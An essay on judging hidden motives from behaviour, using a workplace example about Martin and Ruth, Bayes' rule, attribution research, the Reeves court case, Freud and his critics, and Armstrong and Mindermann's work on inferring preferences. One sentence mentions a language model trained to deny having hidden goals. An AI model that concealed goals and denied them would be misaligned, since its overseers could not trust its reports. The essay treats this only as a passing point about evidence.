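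Cheng and Novick point out that doing this properly requires more comparisons than Kelley's three. The students knew how other people respond to this comedian and how John responds to other comedians, but not how other people respond to other comedians. They may have filled this in with their own assumptions, which Cheng and Novick think could explain some of the answers that psychologists had attributed to bias. In one version, everyone laughs at this comedian and John laughs at every comedian, so neither John nor the comedian makes any visible difference, but students still named John as the cause in 45 percent of their answers. If a student assumed that most people don't laugh at most comedians, it was reasonable to think there was something unusual about John.

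The missing comparison could mislead the coworker too. Suppose the firm has a custom that managers don't invite the person who audits their budget, and Ruth audits Martin's. Other people invite Ruth, Martin invites everyone else, and he leaves her out every time. This looks personal by all three of Kelley's measures. The coworker would discover the custom only by checking whom the other managers leave out.

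Repeated slights are also stronger evidence of hostility when they are of different kinds. The auditing custom explains the invitations but not the lateness, and a real school run would explain the lateness but not the gossip. If the coworker's behaviour needs three unrelated innocent explanations, each with a one-in-five chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or less than one in a hundred. Hostility alone could explain all three slights. Twelve missed invitations are weaker evidence because a single old list could account for all of them.

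### What an act costs, and what it achieves

Two years before Kelley, Edward Jones and Keith Davis published a theory of what they called correspondent inference. An inference is correspondent when you explain an act by a matching quality in the person, such as explaining a hostile act by hostility. Jones and Davis thought an act supports such an inference to the extent that it shows how the person differs from the average person.

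Part of their theory concerns what the person gave up and what he got. Suppose Martin moves the summer party from Thursday to Friday. On Friday a bigger room is free, the food is cheaper, and Ruth is away. Any of these could have been his reason, so the move is weak evidence that he wanted to avoid her. If the only difference between the two days is that Ruth is away on Friday, the move is much stronger evidence. Only the effects that differ between the options matter, and the fewer there are, the more clearly the choice reveals what he wanted.

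The strength of the inference also depends on whether most people would want the act's effects. If Martin praises the director's new plan, we learn little about what he thinks of it, because most people in his position would do the same. We learn more if he snubs Ruth when his project depends on her, because most people would avoid doing that. In terms of Bayes' rule, an act that almost anyone would perform is about equally likely under every hypothesis, so it gives us little reason to favour any of them.

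This is why the table should include the harm to Martin. Slights that do him no harm, or that help his career, could have many motives. A careless man usually becomes more careful once his carelessness starts to hurt him, and an ambitious man has no reason to offend someone whose help he needs. The more the slights hurt Martin, the fewer ordinary motives can explain them. But the coworker has to be sure that Martin knows about the harm. If nobody has told him that his project depends on Ruth, he isn't knowingly accepting harm to himself by slighting her.

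It also follows that we shouldn't explain an act by someone's character when his situation already explains it. If Martin's job is to report errors, his reports of Ruth's errors are no evidence of hostility. They aren't evidence against it either, since a man who hates Ruth might be delighted to have the job. The coworker should leave the reports out and look at what Martin does when the job doesn't require it. (Observers often fail to make this allowance.)

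### Removing a motive and predicting what comes next

When the promotion went to a third person, Martin no longer had that reason to undermine Ruth. If rivalry were the main explanation, the slights should have stopped or at least become rarer, so the table assigns their persistence a probability of only 0.05 under rivalry. This one piece of evidence is 12 times as likely under hostility.

Events like this are useful because they distinguish between hypotheses that had made the same predictions until then. But they test only the motive that has gone away. A habit can also continue after its motive is gone, and losing a promotion can leave a grudge. If Martin began as a rival and came to resent Ruth over the promotion, the coworker would have been wrong about him in January but right in September.

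So far, the coworker has been explaining past events, which makes it easy to favour a theory you already prefer, because you can decide how probable the evidence was after seeing it. Making a prediction first prevents this. Suppose the coworker circulates a complete staff list before the next party, so that nobody can forget a name, and writes down beforehand how likely Martin is to leave Ruth out, again using invented numbers: 0.7 if he is hostile, 0.1 if he is careless, 0.2 if he is a rival and 0.3 otherwise. The probability that he is hostile then rises from 0.77 to 0.93 if he leaves her out, and falls to 0.54 if he invites her.

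Whether Martin invites Ruth is a test only if the coworker is willing to accept either result. If he invites her, the coworker might dismiss the invitation as an attempt to hide his hostility, but the 0.3 chance that he would invite her if he were hostile already allows for that.

### When a cover story turns out to be false

The coworker already knows that Martin's children are grown up. If Martin himself had blamed the school run for his lateness, the coworker could have ruled out that innocent explanation and would also have known that Martin had said something untrue.

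Employers who discriminate seldom admit it, so courts often have to decide what a false excuse proves. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000) concerned Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor who had worked at the company for 40 years. The company fired him in 1995 and said he had kept inaccurate attendance records. Reeves said the real reason was his age.

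Reeves had good answers to the company's explanation. Most of the supposed errors were entries recording that someone had arrived at 7 a.m. for the 7 a.m. shift. Reeves and another supervisor testified that the time clock often failed to read employees' cards, so they checked who was at work and wrote the time in by hand. Reeves also testified that, on the day he lost his job, Powe Chesnut, a director, blamed him for not reporting an employee's absence on two days in September, both of which Reeves had spent in hospital.

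The jury found for Reeves, but an appeals court overturned the verdict. The court accepted that a reasonable jury could disbelieve the company, but it said Reeves still had to show that age was the motive, and it found his other evidence too weak.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Reeves had already shown that he was over 40 and qualified, and that the company had fired him and replaced him with people in their thirties. The Court held that these basic facts, together with good reason to disbelieve the employer, may be enough for a jury to find discrimination. It reasoned that dishonesty about an important fact can be evidence of guilt, because people often lie to hide what they have done. It added that the employer is in the best position to know why it acted, so when its stated reason is false, discrimination "may well be the most likely alternative explanation".

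But the jury doesn't have to draw that conclusion. In an earlier case, the Court had said that the jury must believe the claim of discrimination, not just disbelieve the employer. An employer may have lied to hide something else, and the Court quoted a lower court's remark that the inference then "will be weak or nonexistent". The employer can also win if the records conclusively show another, lawful reason, or if there is only weak evidence that the excuse was false and plenty of independent evidence that nobody discriminated.

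Bayes' rule explains why both halves of this are reasonable. Proving the school run false rules out one rival explanation, and its share of the probability passes to those that remain. The lie is also evidence for any hypothesis on which Martin has something to hide. That includes hostility, but also a weekly hospital appointment that he keeps private and that falls on the day of Ruth's talks. If he would be equally likely to lie in either case, the lie can't help the coworker choose between them. The lie supports hostility most strongly when the coworker has independent evidence that Martin is hostile and no evidence of anything else he would want to hide.

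The Court's second reason is weaker outside the courtroom, because it assumes that whoever gives the excuse knows the real reason. A company can usually find out why it fired someone, but Martin may not know why he is late. Freud's patient with the umbrella gave a false reason in good faith, and so did the shoppers who praised the quality of identical stockings. Martin is unlikely to be mistaken about whether he has children at school, so the school run would have been a lie. But if he had said only that Ruth's talks are dull, he might have believed it, and the coworker could show that they are lively without showing that he was dishonest.

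Reeves also had the kind of evidence Kelley would have looked for. Joe Oswalt, a supervisor about 24 years younger than Reeves, said that Chesnut tolerated a good deal from him but treated Reeves like a child. Company records showed that the two men had nearly identical rates of productivity in 1993, but only Reeves went on probation. The company pointed out that it employed many managers over 50. The U.S. Supreme Court called this relevant but not decisive. That seems right to me, since a man can dislike one older employee without disliking all of them.

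### A competent enemy or a hopeless friend

In the table, the chance of repeated slights is 0.7 if Martin is hostile. That number depends on the assumption that hostile people do things that hurt the person they dislike, and have some idea of which things hurt. If Martin were hostile but had little idea of what hurts Ruth, he might try to ruin her evening by inviting her to a party that she enjoyed.

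What someone does depends on what he wants, what he believes, and how good he is at getting what he wants. His behaviour is evidence only about the combination of the three. If we change our view of his beliefs or competence, we can adjust our view of his wishes and still predict the same behaviour.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a strong version of this. Armstrong and Mindermann were interested in machines that learn what people want by watching them. They describe a person with two components. The reward function, R, assigns a value to each action in each situation, so it represents what the person wants. The planner, p, turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The resulting behaviour is the policy, π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and has to work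 out p and R.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more watching can't help. Even so, any reward function at all fits the behaviour if you choose a suitable planner. At least three accounts of Martin will always be available:

- **The competent enemy.** Martin wants Ruth to do badly and is reasonably good at bringing this about.
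- **The hopeless friend.** Martin wants Ruth to do well, but reliably does whatever an enemy would do.
- **The man with no goal.** Martin wants nothing either way, and his planner simply produces this behaviour whatever he wants.

Reversing both components turns the enemy into the friend. Let −R be the opposite of R, so that Martin dislikes everything he valued under R. Let −p be a planner that takes any set of wants and does what p would do with the opposite wants. Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, because the two reversals cancel out. The friend and the enemy therefore behave identically in every situation, including ones that have never arisen.

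The coworker can't rule out that Martin is a hopeless friend by looking at how he treats other people. His other colleagues benefit from his kindness, which suggests that he knows how to be kind. But he might instead wish the coworker well and everyone else ill, and keep achieving the opposite by mistake. This account is absurd, but it fits his treatment of everyone as well as the ordinary one does. Both accounts give every piece of evidence the same likelihood, so by Bayes' rule the odds the coworker gave them at the start will never change.

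### Why the simplest account may be the wrong one

Occam's razor is the principle that we should prefer the simplest account that fits the facts. It barely helps us choose between the hopeless friend and the competent enemy if we measure simplicity as Armstrong and Mindermann do, by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of the account. The two accounts are then almost equally simple, because adding two minus signs to one program gives the other.

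The account in which Martin has no goal is even simpler. Any complete account of Martin has to reproduce everything he would do, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The account with no goal is barely longer than that. An account that most people would find sensible is much longer, because it has to separate what Martin wants from the particular ways in which he fails to get it.

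Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how much detail this takes with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of someone's wants and mistakes would have to specify how strong this effect is for that person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians have given systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people change their minds about what is rational when they hear an opposing argument. An account of Martin that we would accept therefore includes information about our standards as well as about him.

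Armstrong and Mindermann prove that reversing an account hardly changes its complexity, provided the programming language is reasonable. They argue only informally that the account we would accept is more complicated than the empty ones. But the proof about reversal is enough to support the point about Martin, because it shows that preferring simpler accounts doesn't help us distinguish an enemy from a friend.

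A machine that is trying to help someone could do serious harm. Whatever it does, the person could have wants that fit everything the machine has seen, but under which its action is at least half as harmful as the worst action it could have taken.

### What breaks the tie

People can tell friends from enemies, and they often agree about which is which. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions. Some are about what humans are likely to want, and others are about what roughly rational behaviour looks like.

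The most obvious assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want, apart from random mistakes. Under this assumption, it is very unlikely that Martin wants Ruth at his parties and just keeps forgetting her. If he forgot her one time in ten, the chance of his leaving her off 12 lists in a row would be about one in a trillion. But the assumption fails when someone makes the same mistake every time. Suppose Martin likes Ruth and wrongly believes that parties make her miserable. He will leave her off all 12 lists out of kindness, and an observer who allows only for random mistakes will conclude that he wants to keep her away.

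So the coworker has to allow for false beliefs, and can do that best by finding a situation in which Martin's beliefs are known. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as though his is even stronger. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. Two explanations fit her call. She may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

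We could test whether Alice wants the money by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards. If she calls when she is certain to win and folds when she is certain to lose, she wants the money. Examining her decision procedure would also work, if we could be sure what each part of it meant. Armstrong and Mindermann add that even the test with known cards relies on assumptions, since an Alice who always acted against her own goals would fold winning hands because she wanted the money.

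I don't think the coworker needs to worry about perfectly reversed people. Nobody has met one, and a person who always did the opposite of what would get him fed would soon starve. We have good general reasons to think people are roughly competent at ordinary things, although we can't get those reasons from Martin's guest lists alone. The friend with a false belief is a more serious rival explanation, because most of us have acted on a false belief at some time.

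To test whether Martin is Ruth's enemy or a friend who misjudged her, the coworker could tell him that Ruth enjoys parties, has noticed she is never invited, and is upset by it. A friend should be dismayed and start inviting her. An enemy would learn that the slights are working, but he may also start inviting her because he now knows someone is watching. The coworker should therefore look at what Martin does when he doesn't expect anyone to check, such as whether he still passes on Ruth's mistakes to people in other departments.

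## Can a denial be evidence for what it denies?

The coworker put the probability that Martin is hostile at 0.77 without counting his denial. Someone who has read some psychoanalysis might say that the denial makes hostility more likely, because people deny most firmly what they most want to hide. In 1915 Freud argued only that a sincere denial can be mistaken. In his short 1925 essay "Negation", he argued that a denial can reveal what the patient denies.

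### "It's not my mother"

Freud's best-known example is a patient who says, "You ask who this person in the dream can be. It's not my mother." Freud concludes that it is his mother. Another patient says that Freud will now think he means to be insulting, but that he has no such intention. Freud takes this to mean that an insult had just occurred to the patient. He thinks a repressed idea can become conscious as long as the patient rejects it at the same time.

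Kinnucan (2012), in *The Beginning of No*, discusses a patient who says that his mother was not in his dream. He quotes Freud's claim that there is "no stronger evidence" of an important association than such a denial. Kinnucan admits that this looks like a game the analyst always wins, but defends it with a comparison. If a man tells you that his mother was not in her room, you can infer that he went there expecting to find her, since he doesn't list the thousand other things that were not there. Similarly, the patient must have thought of his mother to say that she was not in his dream.

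This is a good argument that the patient thought of his mother, but it doesn't show that he dreamed about her or has hidden feelings about her. Zupančič (2012), in *Not-Mother*, accepts that somebody else may really have appeared in the dream, but thinks the important fact for the analyst is that "not my mother" came up when the patient described it. She adds that Freud's inference holds only if the patient raises the denied idea himself.

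Martin's denial fails that condition because the coworker introduced the idea of hatred by asking whether he hated Ruth. It would be different if the coworker had asked who was coming to the summer party and Martin had replied, "I've got nothing against Ruth, you know." Hostility would then already have been on his mind, perhaps because he felt it or because a friend had accused him of it the week before.

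### Freud's answer to the charge that he always wins

A psychoanalyst uses a patient's dreams, remarks and behaviour to work out a forgotten part of the patient's childhood, and then tells the patient about it. Freud calls this a construction. For example, the analyst might say that the patient had his mother to himself until a baby arrived, and that she was never again devoted to him alone. In *Constructions in Analysis*, Freud (1937) replies to a scientist who had accused analysts of playing "Heads I win, tails you lose". According to the scientist, the analyst claims to be right if the patient agrees, and if the patient disagrees, the analyst calls this resistance and still claims to be right.

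Freud says analysts don't reason like this, because neither a yes nor a no settles the matter. A patient may say yes because he recognises the truth, but he may also say it to keep the analyst from looking further. Freud therefore gives no weight to a yes unless the patient then produces new memories that fit the construction and extend it.

Freud thinks a patient's no is worth even less as evidence than a yes. Occasionally the patient is right to disagree, but more often he is resisting either the construction or something else about the analysis. He may also be objecting to what the analyst has left out. Freud says that a no is not evidence that the construction is correct. This seems to contradict "Negation", but "Negation" discusses ideas that patients brought up themselves, whereas here the analyst has suggested the idea.

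Freud relies instead on what the patient says next. He once warned a colleague's wife that refusing to have sex with her husband might damage his health or break up the marriage. The husband interrupted to say that an Englishman whom Freud had diagnosed with a brain tumour "has died too". The "too" puzzled Freud, because nobody had mentioned a death. He later decided his colleague meant that Freud was right about the marriage too, as he had been about the tumour. Freud likewise treats a patient's associations as confirmation when they resemble the construction. If the construction is wrong, he says, the patient usually shows no reaction, and if nothing further develops, the analyst should admit his mistake.

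This answers the scientist's charge, but the indirect evidence also has problems. Freud thinks a patient who says "I should never have thought of that" is confirming the construction, but people also say this about suggestions they find absurd. He allows that a patient who doesn't react may do so later. He also says that when guilt or a need to suffer makes patients resist getting better, a correct construction makes their symptoms worse. An analyst could fairly use that as a test if he had identified such a patient beforehand, but if he decided only afterwards that the patient was of this kind, he could treat both recovery and decline as confirmation.

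### Why denial and admission cannot both count against Martin

Suppose a hostile man in Martin's position would deny being hostile with probability 0.90, and a man who isn't hostile would deny it with probability 0.98. (The other 2 percent might be joking or mistake a passing irritation for hostility.) These numbers, like the earlier ones, are invented.

If 770 of 1,000 men in Martin's position were hostile and the coworker asked all 1,000, 693 of the hostile men would deny it and 77 would admit it. Of the 230 who weren't hostile, about 225 would deny it and 5 would say they were hostile. So about 75 percent of the men who denied being hostile would be hostile (693 of 918), compared with about 94 percent of those who said they were hostile (77 of 82).

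If Martin denies being hostile, the coworker's probability that he is hostile should therefore fall slightly, from 0.77 to about 0.75. If he admits it, the probability should rise to about 0.94. The denial makes little difference because nearly everyone would deny being hostile, whatever they felt.

The two groups contain 770 hostile men between them, so hostile men can't make up more than 77 percent of both. In general, if H is hostility, D is a denial and A is an admission, and Martin must give one reply or the other:

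P(H) = P(D) × P(H | D) + P(A) × P(H | A)

The coworker's probability before asking must equal the average of the probabilities after each of the two possible replies, weighted by how likely each reply is, so if one reply would raise the probability, the other must lower it. Here the average is 0.918 × 0.755 + 0.082 × 0.944 = 0.77.

Someone who thinks Martin's denial makes it more likely that he hates Ruth must also think a confession would have made it less likely, which hardly anyone would accept.

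Freud's position in 1937 is consistent with this rule. If patients are as likely to say no when a construction is right as when it is wrong, neither a no nor a yes should change the analyst's confidence in it. The same is true if Martin says, out of good manners, that he is fond of all his colleagues, or if developers have trained a language model to deny having hidden goals whether or not it has any.

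### When the way someone denies it matters

Although denials in general can't be evidence for what they deny, a particular kind of denial can be. Suppose hostile men are more likely than others to deny it vehemently. We can split the denials from the previous calculation into two kinds without changing their totals:

| Martin's reply | Probability if hostile | Probability if not hostile | Probability of hostility afterwards |
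|---|---|---|---|
| Vehement denial | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Calm denial | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Admission | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

A vehement denial is now evidence against Martin, but a calm one is stronger evidence in his favour than before, lowering the probability to 0.70 instead of 0.75. If the coworker would have taken shouting as a sign of guilt, they should take Martin's not shouting as some evidence of innocence.

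Hostile men may not be more vehement than innocent ones. People who are falsely accused also get angry, and if they shout just as often, the shouting is not evidence either way. The coworker could recall how Martin reacted when someone wrongly accused him of losing a file. If he was furious for a week, he is probably just as vehement when he is innocent.

An oddly specific denial can be much stronger evidence. Suppose the coworker mentions only that Ruth keeps missing parties, and Martin replies, "I never crossed her name off the March list." The coworker hadn't known that anyone had crossed it off. If 5 percent of hostile men and half a percent of other men would let such a remark slip, it raises the probability that Martin is hostile from 0.77 to 0.97. If he doesn't say it, the probability falls only to 0.76, because most hostile men wouldn't have said it either. The coworker should still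 check how Martin knew about the list, since he may have seen it on somebody else's desk.

The same reasoning applies to the denial Martin volunteers when asked about the party. If it counts against him, every conversation in which he doesn't bring up his feelings about Ruth counts slightly in his favour. An observer who remembers the denial but forgets those conversations will be too suspicious.

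### Popper's objection

The philosopher Karl Popper made a broader complaint about psychoanalysis. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would show it to be false. He imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save the child. A Freudian could say that the first man suffers from repression and that the second has redirected his impulses into something admirable. Popper could not think of any human behaviour that a Freudian could not explain.

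An observer could treat Martin the same way, concluding that he hates Ruth if he slights her, and that he is hiding his hatred behind its opposite, which psychoanalysts call reaction formation, if he gives her many gifts. But if slights and gifts are the only two ways he might behave, they can't both be evidence of hatred, just as denial and admission can't. An explanation that fits every possible act equally well gets no support from any of them.

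Popper argued that the cases analysts collected as confirmation of Freud's claims did not confirm them. He did not conclude that Freud was wrong, and he thought that much of what Freud said was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

In *Depth psychology and self-deception*, Lockie (2003) argues that objections like Popper's apply to psychoanalysis as a method of investigation, but not to the theory that people have what he calls a dynamic unconscious. In that theory, the mind has parts with motives of their own, which can conceal things from one another. Lockie compares it to the theory that objects can act on each other at a distance, which some physicists, including Newton, have stated in a testable form. If Lockie is right, the coworker can reject Freud's way of reading denials and still believe that Martin has motives he doesn't know about, but the coworker needs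 other evidence for them.

### Grünbaum's objection

The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum disagreed with Popper, arguing in *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis* (1984) that Freud's claims are testable but poorly supported. Freud thought, for example, that repressed homosexuality causes paranoia. If it does, and people repress homosexuality because society condemns it, paranoia should become rarer as society becomes more tolerant. Grünbaum also pointed out that Freud sometimes changed his mind because of evidence, as when he gave up his early theory that childhood sexual abuse causes hysteria.

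Grünbaum's main concern was suggestion. An analyst who expects to find hatred may ask about it, look interested when the patient mentions it, and so lead the patient to produce evidence of it. Gagnon (1967) describes how this could happen without anyone intending it. Analysts want some good sessions, and a patient may report ugly desires, some of them false, to make his analyst less anxious. A patient who is trying to please his analyst will also produce new material after an interpretation, so new material doesn't reliably show that the interpretation was correct, although many analysts thought it did.

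In 1937 Freud dismissed the danger as greatly exaggerated and said that he had never abused suggestion in his practice. Grünbaum found a better answer in a lecture Freud had given twenty years earlier, and called it the tally argument, because Freud says there that a patient will overcome his conflicts only if what the analyst tells him tallies with something real in him. Grünbaum set the argument out roughly like this:

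1. A patient's neurosis is lastingly cured only if he gains correct insight into its causes, and only analysis can give him that insight.
2. Analysis has lastingly cured many patients.
3. So the interpretations that those patients accepted were largely correct.

If the first premise were true, suggestion would not be a serious problem, because patients who accepted false interpretations would stay ill. Grünbaum thought the premise was false. Some neurotic patients recover without treatment, as Freud later accepted, and others recover after treatments that don't involve interpreting their childhood. Grünbaum also doubted that analysts had shown their patients did better than people who recovered in these ways.

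*Constructions in Analysis* weakens the argument further. Freud admits there that patients often never remember the event the analyst has described, and only become convinced that it happened. He says this conviction helps them as much as a memory would. But people can be just as convinced of something false, so if conviction is enough for a cure, a cure doesn't show that the analyst's description was correct.

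The coworker could create the same problem by asking Martin every week how he really feels about Ruth. If Martin eventually agreed that he must hate her, this would be weaker evidence than one irritated message he sent before the coworker ever raised the subject.

### Does open hostility hide attraction?

Psychologists have tested reaction formation in experiments, most famously by testing the idea that some men are hostile to gay people because they are attracted to men themselves. Adams, Wright and Lohr (1996), in *Is Homophobia Associated With Homosexual Arousal?*, studied 64 men who described themselves as exclusively heterosexual. A questionnaire about their attitudes to gay people classed 35 as homophobic and 29 as not. All the men watched sexually explicit videos of a man and a woman, two women, and two men, while a device measured changes in penis circumference.

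Both groups responded to the videos with women in them, but only the homophobic men, as a group, responded to the video of two men. Of them, 54 percent had a definite response to it, compared with 24 percent of the others. The two groups scored similarly on an aggression questionnaire, so the homophobic men weren't simply more aggressive in general.

This is striking because Adams and his colleagues measured arousal independently of how anyone interpreted the men's hostility. But they didn't establish what caused the arousal. They describe a rival explanation, based on the work of the psychologist David Barlow, in which anxiety produced it, and they say future research should test the two explanations. Even if the men were attracted to other men, they may have lied about it or been unaware of it.

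The study also included only 35 homophobic men, a fifth of whom showed no significant response. Scientific American's *Single, Angry, Straight Male... Seeks Same?* suggests that many young homophobic men may secretly have homosexual desires, but the sample is too small to show how many do.

In 2012 Netta Weinstein and her colleagues published four studies of students in the United States and Germany. Participants sorted words and pictures as gay or straight after the word "me" or "others" had flashed on the screen too briefly to notice. The researchers took relatively fast sorting of gay items after "me" as a sign of some implicit attraction to one's own sex. Among participants who called themselves straight, those with this pattern tended to be more hostile to gay people and were more likely to describe their fathers as controlling and homophobic.

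These results fit reaction formation, but they depend on response times, which are a noisy measure of any one person's attitudes. Someone may also respond quickly because he worries that people will think he is gay, not because he is attracted to men.

Other researchers have failed to find the connection. In 2013 Cara MacInnis and Gordon Hodson used a different measure of implicit attraction with heterosexual men and women, and found no sign that those attracted to their own sex were more hostile to gay people. Women with more implicit attraction to their own sex tended to view gay people more positively. In 2016 Boris Cheval and his colleagues tracked the eye movements of 38 heterosexual men. The more homophobic men looked longer at pictures of men than at pictures of women only if they had shown a strong automatic tendency to approach such pictures in an earlier task. That same year, much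 of the same team measured how much men's pupils widened in another study, and linked homophobia to a low interest in sexuality in general.

Most hostility to gay people may be explainable without hidden attraction. A psychologist quoted in the University of Arkansas's *Disgust, Not Fear, Drives Homophobia, Say UA Psychologists* suspects that it comes from disgust learned from other people, and that it resembles racism more than a phobia. Few people think that racists secretly wish to belong to the race they despise. So although the experiments give some support to the idea that a few men's hostility hides attraction, they don't justify telling a particular hostile man that he must be gay.

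Brain Blogger's *New Evidence of Homophobes' Secret Attraction for Men* (2016) suggests that some homophobic men in a later experiment showed no attraction because they are good at managing stress and hiding their attraction. That may be true of some of them, but if both attraction and a lack of it are taken to support the theory, the experiment can't count against it. Brain Blogger also proposes checking this by measuring stress, which should make hidden impulses harder to control. If homophobic men still show no attraction under severe stress, they are much less likely to have been hiding any.

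## How do observers misjudge what lies behind behaviour?

The coworker has assumed that Martin chose to leave Ruth off the guest lists. Suppose the director had ordered him to, because of a dispute over her contract. Most people would agree that we could then infer much less about Martin from the missing invitations. In experiments, though, people still infer attitudes from acts they know someone else required.

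### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, gave American students a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba and asked what its writer really thought of Castro. In their second experiment, they presented the essay as the draft of a student debater's opening speech. They told some readers that the debater had chosen his side and others that the team's adviser had chosen it for him. Both groups estimated his attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

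| Who chose the side | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 57.7 | 22.9 | 34.8 |
| The adviser | 41.3 | 23.7 | 17.6 |

The readers made some allowance for the adviser, since the difference halved. But if an assigned side reveals nothing about the writer, the difference should have disappeared. Observers tend to infer an attitude that corresponds to the act even when the situation explains it, which psychologists call correspondence bias.

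Readers of an assigned essay for Castro knew that the writer had been told which side to take, and rated the writer's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Jones and Harris also had some readers write an essay on an assigned side before judging someone else's, but this had no systematic effect on their judgements.

Each group in that experiment was small, but the finding has replicated very well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a later version with 7,197 people, using essays about the death penalty. On a scale from 1 (against it) to 15 (in favour), readers rated writers assigned to support it at 10.98 on average and writers assigned to oppose it at 4.45, a difference of 1.82 standard deviations. If the ratings are normally distributed, then about 90 percent of the time, a random reader of the supporting essay would rate its writer as more in favour than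 a random reader of the opposing essay would. About half of the 28 findings it tested failed to replicate, so this is one of the more reliable results in social psychology.

### Is it a mistake?

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"*, accept the finding but doubt that it shows bad reasoning, because people sometimes refuse instructions. Only about two-thirds of students complied when a researcher asked them in 1980 to write in support of a controversial school policy. Someone who loathed Castro might have refused to write the essay, so someone who wrote it probably doesn't loathe him.

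Walker and colleagues represent a person's disposition as a number d and the pressure of the situation as a number s. Positive numbers favour the act and negative numbers oppose it. The probability of the act is then:

P(act) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s + d))

A neutral person (d = 0) under no pressure (s = 0) has a 50 percent chance of acting. An instruction that adds pressure of 2 raises the chance to 88 percent. An observer who assumes this should still infer something about the writer's attitude, though less than if the writer had chosen freely. The observer should infer almost nothing only when more than about 98 percent of people would obey.

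To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 99 percent of managers who are hostile to Ruth would obey the director's order to leave her out, and 85 percent of other managers would. If the coworker starts with a probability of 0.10 that Martin is hostile, his obedience raises it only to 0.11, while a refusal lowers it to below 0.01. Obedience to the order is weak evidence of hostility because most managers would obey either way, but refusal is strong evidence against hostility because hostile managers would rarely refuse.

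This defence shows that a rational observer could produce this pattern, but not that the students were rational, because Walker and colleagues chose plausible values for s and d instead of fitting them to the data. One of Jones and Harris's results is also hard to defend as rational. Some debaters were told to attack Castro but wrote a balanced speech. Readers should have seen them as much keener on Castro than debaters who praised him on instruction, but they rated the two about the same.

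An observer can also reason well from a false assumption. If the coworker thinks that managers often defy the director, but none ever has, the coworker will read too much into it when Martin obeys the director's order to drop Ruth from the summer party. The coworker would learn more from what Martin does beyond his orders, such as dropping her from the Christmas lunch too.

### Explaining ourselves and explaining others

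In 1971 Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett proposed that people explain their own acts by the situation and other people's acts by character, a claim that textbooks repeated for decades. On this view, someone who arrives late to work would blame traffic, while a coworker would say he was late because he is rude.

In 2006, Bertram Malle combined 173 studies of the actor-observer asymmetry, the idea that people explain their own behaviour more by circumstances and other people's more by character. He found almost no general difference. The average effect was between about −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, depending on how he measured it, and roughly zero after he corrected for unpublished studies. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which observers inferred writers' attitudes from assigned essays. Those experiments compare observers' judgements with a standard of good reasoning, whereas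 Malle compared observers with the people they were observing, and both could make the same mistake.

Malle did find the predicted difference for bad events, and the reverse for good ones. People tend to blame their failures on circumstances and credit their successes to themselves, and are less generous to others. The coworker is explaining slights, so the coworker's explanation and Martin's are likely to differ. Martin's appeal to circumstances may be self-serving, but the coworker can't assume that an outsider's explanation is neutral.

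### Seeing hostility in accidents

Some people are quicker than others to see harm as deliberate, a tendency psychologists call hostile attribution bias. In an experiment Kenneth Dodge published in 1980, boys working on a puzzle learned that another boy had spoiled it. When the other boy's intention was unclear, aggressive boys reacted as if he had meant harm, while the rest reacted as if it had been an accident.

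*Hostile Intent Attribution and Aggressive Behavior in Children Revisited* (Verhoef, Alsem and colleagues, 2019) combined 111 studies with 29,272 participants and found that children who see more hostile intent also tend to be more aggressive. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations, according to *Rumination Mediates the Relation of Hostile Attribution to Psychological Maladjustment Among Adolescents*. If an aggressive group and a comparison group differed by this much, a randomly chosen child from the aggressive group would see more hostility than one from the comparison group about 59 percent of the time. The link is modest, and its strength varied widely between studies.

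Attributing hostile intent to others may partly cause aggression. *Rumination Mediates* describes a diary study in which aggressive behaviour increased in weeks when hostile attributions did. It also describes several treatments that reduced both, although one trial was an exception. Aggression could also lead to hostile attributions. Verhoef and colleagues describe a theory in which aggressive children get into more conflicts and so have fewer chances to learn that others mean well.

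Calling this a bias can be unfair to the child. The stories researchers use usually have no correct answer, and a boy whose classmates often spoil his things has good reason to suspect the next classmate. Ruth may likewise be right to suspect Martin if other colleagues have deliberately excluded her before, but her suspicion would then be weaker evidence about Martin himself.

Verhoef and colleagues found that the strength of the link depends on how emotionally engaged the children are. If adults are similar, those who tend to see hostility will be most affected by that tendency when they are left out themselves. The coworker should therefore treat Ruth's account as good evidence of what Martin did, but be more careful with her explanation of why he did it.

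### The impulse we approve of

In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported that when a person seems to have two conflicting attitudes, observers tend to treat the one they approve of as the real one. Their participants saw more of a person's "true self" in behaviour they thought was morally good than in behaviour they thought was bad.

One experiment described a man who was conflicted about homosexuality. In one version, he believed it was wrong but felt attracted to men. In the other, he believed it was acceptable but had negative feelings about it. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see whichever side of him accepted homosexuality as his true self, whether that side was a feeling or a belief. So people weren't simply assuming that feelings reveal more of the true self than beliefs do.

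A later study found that people in Russia, Singapore and Colombia also tend to believe that the true self is good. Some of the original researchers took part in it, so independent replications would provide stronger evidence.

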